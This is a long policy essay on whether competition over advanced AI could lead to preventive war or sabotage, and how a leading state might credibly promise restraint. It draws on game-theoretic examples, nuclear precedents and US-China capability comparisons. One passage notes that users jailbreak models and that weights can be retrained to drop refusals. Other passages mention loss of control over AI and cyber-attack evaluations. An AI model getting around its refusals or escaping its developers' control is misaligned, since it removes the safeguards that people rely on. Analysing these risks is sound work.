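A trailing state that can retaliate today may doubt that it will still be able to in ten years. It can try to catch up, steal or sabotage the leading state's work, accept the leading state's terms, or go to war before its position gets worse. War can be a rational choice even for the weaker side, and even when both governments know exactly how the gap will widen.

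### Why the stronger side's promise fails

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement they would both prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. He argued that a state whose power is growing can promise to treat its rival well later, but cannot bind itself to keep the promise once it is strong. The rival knows this, so the two may fail to settle. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon argued that without it, neither the lack of a world government nor one state's growing power is enough to explain the failure. Robert Powell (2006) later showed that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, also lies behind preemptive attacks and some wars over strategic territory.

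Suppose A leads and B trails, and they dispute a sea lane worth 1 in each of three periods. A war would decide who controls it for all remaining periods. B's probability of winning a war is 0.5 now, but only 0.1 from the second period on, when A's new AI enters service. Fighting would subtract 0.1 from B's payoff, whether B won or lost.

If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4. If it waits, the most A can give it today is the whole sea lane for one period, worth 1. After that, A has no reason to offer more than B could get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, so B fights. If A also loses 0.1 in a war, each side expects 1.4 from fighting, less than the 1.5 each would get if A could bind itself to share the sea lane equally throughout.

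B may not be sure that A's AI will work. If it does not, B keeps its even chance, and the last two periods are worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9 to it. With a probability *q* that the shift happens, waiting is worth up to

1 + 0.1*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) = 1.9 − 0.8*q*.

This is more than 1.4 as long as *q* is below 62.5 per cent. B also has more reason to wait if war is more destructive. If war costs B 0.6, fighting now is worth only 0.9. After the shift, B would be better off giving up the sea lane than fighting for it, so it would get 1.0 in the first period and nothing in the last two. Since 1.0 is more than 0.9, B waits even if the shift is certain.

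The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose war costs 0.1 again, but B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in the second period and to 0.1 in the third. In the second period B could expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, so A would have to offer it that much. Waiting is now worth up to 1.5 to B, so B does not fight, even though it ends up just as weak.

These results assume that A can concede everything today, and that after the shift B gets only what a war would be worth to it. B would be more willing to fight if A could concede only half of the sea lane today, and more willing to wait if A had a reason to treat it better later.

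### How much danger a trailing state would tolerate

A state that trails in AI has much more to fear from losing its independence than from losing a sea lane. Patell and Guest model a state that can either start a preventive war, at a loss of *c*, or wait and run a risk *p* that the leading state will later end its independence, a loss of *V*. It waits as long as *p* is no higher than *c*/*V*. If it values the loss from war at 200 and the loss of independence at 1,000, it will tolerate a risk of up to 20 per cent.

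The trailing state loses its independence this way only if a decisive advantage is possible, the leading state gets it, and the leading state uses it against the trailing state's survival. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the overall risk is 12.5 per cent and the trailing state waits. It attacks if AI progress raises the first two chances to 80 per cent each while the third stays at 50, because the overall risk is then 32 per cent.

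This assumes that the attack would work. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the leading state's project, and failure left the danger unchanged, the trailing state would attack only if it thought the risk was above 40 per cent.

Fearon has since written about AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Like Winter-Levy, he does not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, to overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is right, a trailing state with a well-protected arsenal can safely wait. Weisiger also thinks preventive war over AGI should be unlikely, provided policymakers share his doubts about AI wonder weapons.

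Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that a state could attack because it wrongly believes a rival will soon be able to disarm it. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants advised the American government after an AGI arrived. Those who thought the first state to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

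China's beliefs are harder to judge from outside. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, China will probably follow American projects closely, partly through spies. But it also notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares this doubt has little reason to attack, but if it is wrong, it may change its mind suddenly and late.

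### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect trailing states to turn to sabotage, and they want the threat of it to deter any state from making an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the superpowers' nuclear stalemate. If a state made such a bid, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin by spying on it, then secretly tamper with its software or chips, then openly hack its data centres and power supply, and finally bomb them.

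They believe the major AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it safer by spelling out these steps in advance, building data centres far from cities and agreeing on which projects count as threatening.

Patell and Guest's threshold shows why sabotage is more likely than war. If covert sabotage brings the trailing state a loss of only 20 and has an even chance of stopping the project, it is worthwhile once the risk to the state's independence passes 4 per cent. But the loss is that small only if the leading state fails to trace the sabotage or chooses not to retaliate. Data centres are physically vulnerable. In March 2026 Iran, a far weaker military power than the United States, bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But those were commercial sites near Iran, and a guarded project inside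 the United States or China would be much harder and more dangerous to attack.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear state only has to retaliate after someone attacks it, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction a state has to attack first, based on what a rival's software might soon be able to do. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks it would be hard to make this threat clear. Nobody can yet describe the capability that would trigger an attack, or list reliable signs that a rival is close to it. If everyone agrees that the prize is enormous, the threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing it. The idea also assumes that developing such AI crosses an obvious line, and that a state's armed forces can then put the AI to use.

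Lonergan finds deterring particular uses of military AI more plausible. Great powers have struggled to deter hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks. She concedes that threats to data centres, energy supplies and access to chips could influence a rival's decisions.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea against other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Patell and Guest quote the pair's claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Distrust is a good reason to want a threat of sabotage, but it does not help a government decide when to carry out the threat, and Lonergan's objection is strong on this point. Deterrence can survive some vagueness, since NATO never told Moscow exactly what would make it use nuclear weapons. But a state that does not know what its rival will tolerate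 could provoke an attack with what it believes is ordinary research.

Several analysts at RAND would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls the sabotage proposal compelling but prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want a more resilient AI industry, inspired by the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

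The two approaches conflict, because deterrence by sabotage works only while projects stay vulnerable. Suppose spreading and hardening data centres cut an attack's chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent. A war with losses of 200 would then never be worthwhile for the trailing state, and the threshold for sabotage would rise from 4 to 20 per cent. But hardening takes years and does not reduce the trailing state's fear. A trailing state that sees the work under way has a reason to strike before it is finished, so the leading state would do better to harden its data centres before it has a threatening lead.

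### Whether racing defeats itself

Some Americans want their government to win a race to superintelligence because they think the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that premise for the sake of argument but concludes that it is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give the United States such an advantage, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than letting the project finish.

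On their account, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held. The first is that its rivals have not realised what superintelligence means, in which case there is nobody to race against. The second is that it keeps the project secret, which is unlikely because the project needs huge data centres and even the wartime atomic bomb project leaked. The third is that its rivals believe they could win, which requires a close race and leaves no spare time for safety. Better security would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the leading state's work, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

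They also argue that only very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would match or interrupt slower progress. But developers are most likely to lose control of an AI system when progress is rapid. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would hold enormous power at home, which could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

The first condition is the weakest. A government might race because it expects its rivals to start taking the technology seriously in three years and hopes to finish by then, which is risky but not self-contradictory.

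Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. By this logic, states need less trust to avoid a race when racing seems more dangerous. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back, 8 if it races alone, 4 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. It should then hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. If greater danger lowers the payoff to 3 for racing alone and 1 when both race, it should hold back if it is more than 12.5 per cent sure.

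But if racing alone is worth 12, a state does best to race whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and RAND has published a game-theoretic study in which the AGI race can take that form. Whether it does depends mostly on how likely a government thinks it is that it will lose control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that sees a 10 per cent chance of this and builds superintelligence anyway, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build it otherwise. Their argument should persuade a government that takes loss of control seriously, but a government confident of keeping control could accept all of its logic and still race.

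### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would supply an Iraqi bomb. In September 2007 they destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Syria denied that it had been a reactor, did not retaliate and never rebuilt it. Iran's programme has survived both sabotage and bombing. The attack on Osirak may have backfired. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the attack turned a drifting effort into a determined secret weapons programme.

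The United States came close to a similar decision about China. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help limit the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. The following year a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much and that an attack would probably only delay it. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb a month later. In the terms of the sea-lane example, Johnson and his advisers expected too small a shift in power to justify a war.

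Most nuclear programmes escaped attack. The United States debated preventive war against the Soviet Union and decided against it. Britain and France were American allies, so their programmes are weak evidence of how states treat rivals. India and Pakistan are better evidence, since they had fought three wars by 1971 and neither bombed the other's nuclear plants. The United States prepared to attack North Korea's reactor in 1994 but made a deal instead. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, compared cases from 1941 to 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if they had recently fought the country building it, if that country was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests diverged from their own.

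None of the attackers was a trailing state trying to stop a nuclear-armed leader. Israel, the main attacker, was protecting its own regional monopoly. Pearl Harbor is probably the best-known attack by a trailing state on a stronger one, though the United States had no nuclear weapons at the time. In 1941 Japan was short of oil because of an American embargo and could not match the American shipbuilding programme, so it went to war while its navy still had a chance.

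This pattern fits the findings of RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That makes sense because a state with a monopoly has better weapons and a weaker target. This also means a trailing state has to worry about being attacked as it catches up.

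In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes at length from another version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Clark, 2025). On this account, the pressure to attack depends on the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The pressure is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a rapid, lasting military advantage. Leaders who believed all this, and who thought they could avoid a general war, might gamble on an attack.

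Patell and Guest place RAND's work at the low extreme on the likelihood of preventive war and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also sees a significant risk, mainly because of the commitment problem. The historical record supports RAND's view on deliberate war against a nuclear-armed state. It is less reassuring about sabotage, which states have used against nuclear programmes even when unwilling to start a war.

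### When a wide lead keeps the peace

The sea-lane example can also support the view that a wide lead keeps the peace. Suppose B's chance of winning has already fallen to 0.1 and will stay there. Fighting over all three periods is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. A can offer B 0.1 in each period, for a total of 0.3, and both do better than they would by fighting. Changes in the gap cause the danger, so a state with an overwhelming lead may be safer than one just pulling ahead. The two sides are also less likely to disagree about who would win when the lead is obvious.

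William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead after the Soviet collapse was too large for any other great power to challenge. No great power has since fought the United States directly, though the United States has fought weaker states.

AI might produce such a lead quickly enough to avoid the dangerous stage. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* suggests that war would probably become less likely if AGI improved itself so fast that rivals could no longer compete. A trailing state that needs a year to plan an attack cannot stop a shift that takes three months. In her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, Sarah Kreps also favours moving quickly, provided that other governments can follow the progress. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty in which states misjudge each other's AI, and she blames similar uncertainty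 for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

Openness would help prevent wars that start from misjudgement. But in the original example B fought without misjudging anything, because it knew that A's promises would not last. If open progress convinced B that the chance of a shift was 80 per cent rather than 50, B would pass the 62.5 per cent threshold at which fighting becomes the better choice. A leading state could avoid this by moving fast in secret, but it would have to give up the shared understanding that Kreps wants and keep a very large project hidden. In the same volume, Miles Brundage adds that competing at speed already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

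A wide lead also might not make a rival give up. North Korea has faced a much richer and better-armed United States for decades. There has been no second Korean War, but North Korea kept competing and never accepted American terms for long. It built nuclear weapons, which let it threaten the United States without closing any of the other gaps.

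## Whether a leading state can make restraint believable

A trailing state has less reason to attack, sabotage or race if it believes the leading state will leave it alone. Restraint is a leading state's choice not to use its advantage to threaten a rival's survival. Even a government that sincerely intends restraint has to convince its rivals. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince them if it were the only state with AI that outperformed people at nearly all intellectual work. A promise alone would not be enough because of the commitment problem.

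### Two reasons to doubt a promise

The first obstacle, the power-shift problem, is that what a leading state stakes on a promise today may matter much less to it after its power has grown. Suppose the United States deposits $500 billion with a neutral country and agrees to forfeit it if it ever threatens China's survival. That is a little under 2 per cent of annual American output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the deposit would be under 0.2 per cent. Breaking the promise would probably also be more profitable, because China could do less in return. Past good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence, since a state may have behaved well only because others could punish it.

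The second obstacle is the type-shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" is its hidden preferences, which most models of signalling assume stay fixed. But a new president may want different things, and so may the same president once domination becomes possible. Patell and Guest show that even a rival that fully trusts today's government may attack if it thinks such a change is too likely. With the losses used earlier, the threshold is a 20 per cent chance. A 5 per cent annual chance of a change for the worse adds up to about 19 per cent over four years and 23 per cent over five, so a rival that trusts the current government could still decide to attack if it expected the American advantage to arrive in five years.

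### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an action that makes a claim more believable because whoever takes it loses something, either by acting or by going back on it later. Patell and Guest take four kinds from the political scientist Kai Quek, which differ in when the state bears the loss and whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Could an aggressive state imitate it? |
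|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, but a big enough penalty would make it keep the pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A large gift to an international health fund | Yes |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly funding for an international inspectorate | Yes |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit held by a neutral country | Yes, but a big enough deposit would make it keep the promise |

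Suppose the leading state would lose 200 in a preventive war, and its rival will start one unless it sees a signal of restraint. An aggressive government would gain 500 from dominating the rival later, while a restrained government would gain nothing. The restrained government would give up to 200 to the health fund to avoid the war. The aggressive one would give up to 700, because it would avoid the war and also get its chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore match any gift the restrained one was willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from such a gift, whether it is made all at once or in installments.

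A pledge or a deposit can make restraint believable because the state loses it only if it attacks. If a state would lose 600 by attacking and domination is worth 500 to it, even an aggressive government does better to keep its promise. The rival can then rely on the promise even though it still can't tell whether the government is aggressive.

A penalty that large is hard to arrange. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains, and other governments may no longer be strong enough to punish it. Patell and Guest think some reputational loss would remain, because a country might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling the world by force, but they doubt this would be enough. A deposit doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, but it has to grow as the value of domination grows.

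A pledge does reveal a government's intentions in one special case, when an aggressive government is so afraid of its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than promise to leave its advantage unused. In the example, that fear must be worth at least 200 and the penalty for breaking the pledge must be at least 700. The aggressive government then refuses to make the pledge, and the rival attacks it. The pledge is therefore more informative than a gift to a health fund, but it doesn't prevent the war.

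Laws could make a change of intentions slower and more visible. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, by which they mean any attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording would determine which attacks the requirement covered. For example, a bill introduced in 2014 covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons that lasted a few hours might meet neither condition. Existing law also lets presidents restrict notice of some covert actions to a few congressional leaders. Congress could close these gaps, but a later Congress could reopen them or support a first strike.

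### Taking away the option

A more ambitious approach is to make an attack impossible, or nearly so, whatever the government later wants. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. If a rival were sure that such a guarantee worked, it could stop worrying about shifting power and changing intentions.

One option is to build AI models that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. AI companies already publish documents describing how their models should behave and could easily add a rule about sovereignty, but nobody yet knows how to make a model obey it reliably. Users often get models to do what developers have forbidden, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A government planning an attack would presumably have the weights. Even a model that obeyed the rule could help with ordinary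 physics or engineering that people then turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the rule. Ensuring that every successor kept the rule would be harder still, and could make a developer's mistakes hard to correct.

AI chips could themselves enforce limits on how a state uses them. Designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees put a security processor in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, where it checks what the chip is doing and blocks forbidden uses. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that a device could have two security processors, one supplied by each of two rival blocs, and lock if their outputs disagreed. The chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating governments had signed them cryptographically. A state could still leave an agreement to use these chips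 by making chips without the controls, but other states would have time to react.

Nobody has yet built a system that can verify a leading state's promise to restrain its AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. Site inspections, power monitoring and checks of cloud companies' records are possible now. Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's calculations, proofs of how a company trained a model, and remote off-switches all need more research. Requiring several governments to approve a training run cryptographically is speculative. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. A promise that depended on these counters would therefore have little credibility before the early 2030s.

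Verifying the location of chips is closer to everyday use. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia had told him it could meet the tracking requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act. In November 2026 the act was still a bill. It is meant to stop smuggling to China, so it would do nothing to reassure China about American chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that export controls could be a testing ground for methods that later support international agreements, but these methods detect violations and cannot stop them on their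 own.

Escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable, is easy to understand but has not been tried for this purpose. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. Because the United States could use the chips throughout, nobody would have to decide when to return them. But a state strong enough to dominate its rival might also be able to seize the chips, so the host would have to act within minutes. Patell and Guest also mention depositing historical artefacts, which AI could not make more abundant, but few governments would give up global dominance to protect them.

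Weapons could have built-in limits too. A missile might disable itself over a rival's territory, or a drone might fire only at an attacker. American nuclear weapons already have coded locks, but these stop a crew from firing without permission and don't restrain the government, which holds the codes. A rival would have to check that the limits were real, that they covered most of the arsenal, and that nobody could fool the sensors into registering an attack.

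Another idea is an automatic penalty, such as cutting power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so enforcement still depended on governments.

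The leading state could also help its rivals defend themselves, for example by giving them AI models that find flaws in their command networks, which would make those networks harder to compromise covertly. Rivals would be very suspicious of such an offer. When President Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. A rival might also suspect that the software had been deliberately compromised. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards on purpose. Open designs that a rival could inspect would help, but American policy has been moving away from such openness, as the order to keep Anthropic's newest models from foreigners showed.

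### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that fully reassuring a rival would be very hard if it were sure that the United States was about to get a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Doing so might take both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about a rival with realistic doubts, because it would need much less persuading.

Under the 20 per cent limit, the rival has no reason to attack unless it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the United States will both gain the advantage and use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the advantage is certain, the rival must therefore believe that the chance of such misuse is at most 20 per cent. If it sees only a 40 per cent chance that the advantage is possible and that the United States will get it, it can tolerate a 50 per cent chance of misuse. If it puts the chance of the advantage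 below 20 per cent, it has no reason to attack even if it expects the worst of American intentions.

A promise of restraint is also easier to believe when a rival doubts that the advantage will last. A rival that expected to catch up within three years would need the promise to hold only that long. If the chance of American intentions turning aggressive were 5 per cent a year, the chance of it happening within those three years would be about 14 per cent.

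Michael Mazarr's proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suits this more uncertain situation. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to show by its conduct that it won't use new capabilities to subjugate others. He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work. But he expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one state could dominate the rest, and if he is right, even modest reassurance could help a great deal.

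However, the doubts may fade as AI improves. If a rival's estimate of the chance of an American advantage rises from 40 to 80 per cent, the highest chance of misuse it can tolerate falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The leading state would then need to offer more reassurance just as it became more tempted to misuse its advantage. It should therefore start early, particularly on measures that take years to build.

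Some reassurances could make the rival more certain that an American advantage is coming. Suppose the rival sees a 25 per cent chance of an American advantage and a 50 per cent chance of misuse, for an overall risk of 12.5 per cent. Washington then announces strict rules for secret AI-designed weapons. The rival lowers its estimate of misuse to 35 per cent, but it also infers that such weapons are close and raises its estimate of an advantage to 64 per cent. The overall risk rises to about 22 per cent, above the limit. Patell and Guest recognise this danger but think the benefits probably outweigh it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of AI, although companies looking for investors have good reason to do so.

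Mueller also warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals give more weight to actions than to words. Recent American actions have not helped the country's reputation for restraint. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, a January 2026 essay by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, argues for "restraint" in a different sense, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. It contrasts this with the overseas raids and threats to seize land in the first year of Trump's second term. A United States that followed this advice might look less threatening, but the essay also wants the country to build up its AI industry, and nothing in the proposed strategy would bind a later president.

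### The ABM Treaty and forces built for stability

The closest Cold War precedent for giving up an option is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defences, which might have stopped the few missiles that survived a first strike. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they agreed to reduce this to one site.

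The treaty lasted thirty years, partly because cheating was slow and easy to see. A nationwide defence needed huge radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union later admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. A rival would not get that kind of warning if a state broke a promise about AI software.

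The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also required little sacrifice, because interceptors of that period could not have stopped a large attack. The United States closed its only site within months of completing it. Mueller attributes the superpowers' vulnerability far more to the physics of missile defence than to any American desire to remain vulnerable. A state that expected AI to make missile defence work would give up much more by accepting similar limits.

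In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required, and the United States withdrew in 2002. His stated reason was the threat from states such as Iran and North Korea. But by then Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and the American leadership had changed. The promise ended after both changes, as one would expect from Patell and Guest's argument. Russia didn't attack, because its arsenal could easily overwhelm the planned defences. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as a response to the withdrawal.

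Patell and Guest also say that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war. Some of these choices did not last. In 1969 President Nixon told a worried senator that the United States had no programme to build multiple-warhead missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, but by 1974 his defence secretary was asking for more accurate missiles. A later example is the 2010 decision to put only one warhead on each American land-based missile, which makes the missiles less tempting targets because an attacker must use at least one warhead to destroy each of them. But the United States kept spare warheads that it could put back.

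The Soviet Union could accept reversible restraint because it could still retaliate. Mazarr thinks guaranteed retaliation was the true source of peace in the Cold War. The precedents are therefore encouraging for rivals that can still hurt each other, but they provide little evidence about a state that has lost its deterrent and has only a promise to rely on.

### Concessions, inspections and secrets

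Some Americans would object to any concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the purpose is to protect the United States from a war that would be terrible even if it won. That is a good answer as long as the rival wants only to survive. But a rival that learned it could get concessions by threatening preventive war might ask for more, and Patell and Guest leave open how to limit its demands.

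Aarne and Petrie distinguish sovereignty guarantees, which protect a rival's independence while the leading state pulls ahead, from balance-of-power guarantees, which stop the leading state from pulling far ahead. A balance-of-power guarantee might cap the computing power each state could use, or require the leading state to share its best models. Leading states would much prefer to offer sovereignty guarantees. But a trailing state that accepted one could find itself hopelessly behind when someone invented a weapon the agreement had not foreseen. The trailing state has the most bargaining power early on, so it might hold out for a balance-of-power guarantee.

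The more resilient AI industry that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would avoid most of this bargaining, since it would protect the United States whether or not other states trusted American promises. But hardening American data centres would also take away a rival's way of punishing a broken promise. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that shared dangers such as misuse or misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation. These dangers would give the leading state its own reasons to hold back, which a rival might find easier to believe than goodwill.

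*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have told underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also have spied. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Inspectors of AI projects might similarly learn how to copy a model or attack a data centre. Daley adds that a state expecting a lasting monopoly has little incentive to accept monitoring. Inspections would therefore be hardest to get when the leading state expects to keep its monopoly, which is also when its rival most needs them.

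Inspectors also have to know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI needs less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located the sites that house 15 per cent of the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. But at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner, and 200,000 would fill 20 hidden sites of 10,000 each.

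A leading state's promise not to secretly compromise a rival's systems is even harder to believe, because the state would not admit to having access and could not prove that it had none. Even if Chinese inspectors could visit every American data centre, they could not learn there whether an intruder was already inside China's own systems.

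## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI

An inspector of AI projects would have a much vaguer idea of what to look for than an inspector in the Soviet Union in 1946, who would have looked for uranium mines, reactors and bombs. AI and nuclear weapons also differ in several other ways that affect deterrence and restraint. The table compares the atomic bomb during the American monopoly with AI in late 2026.

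| | Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Advanced AI, 2026 | Nuclear lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals see the threshold? | Yes, from a test's fallout | Partly, from public models | Rivals soon learn who has the weapon: weakens |
| Sudden or gradual? | First bomb sudden, useful arsenal gradual | Gradual and uneven | First possession is not a decisive advantage: survives |
| Who owns it? | The state | Mostly private companies | A government can promise restraint by itself: weakens |
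| How does it spread? | Spying, then years of building | Theft, copying and open release | Secrecy only buys time: survives, but it buys less |
| Can its holder demonstrate it? | Yes | Ordinary skills yes, secret access no | A visible weapon deters: weakens |
| One use or many? | Bombs and, later, power stations | Almost any mental work | Inspectors can tell civilian from military work: fails |
| Does its holder control it? | Almost fully | Incompletely | Only people decide to attack: weakens |

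### The size of the American lead

By most measures, the United States leads China in AI by four to nine months. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026 (CAISI 2026). In hacking, the gap is probably a little smaller. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

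Other reports say the lead has nearly disappeared. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by only 2.7 per cent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in one coding test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as a sudden reset of the race. That was probably an overreaction, because the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, as *On Kimi K3* points out.

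The same gap can be a small percentage in score and several months in time. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The Chinese model is less than 5 per cent behind. Its lag is nine months if measured from the January model, which it has overtaken, and three months if measured from the July model, which it has not matched. A straight line through the American scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the lag six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers a fitted line because measuring from the older model overstates the lag and measuring from the newer one understates it, although a line can hide a sudden change.

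General scores can also hide a big difference in one dangerous skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of whether models could turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the best American models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the first model to do that was Claude Mythos Preview, three months earlier.

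The United States has no monopoly on advanced AI, since China has working models of the same kind. It can have a monopoly on a particular capability for some months. In July 2026, American companies may well have been the only ones with models that could often turn a browser flaw into full control, and Chinese companies were probably a few months from matching them. The American nuclear monopoly covered the whole technology and lasted 49 months.

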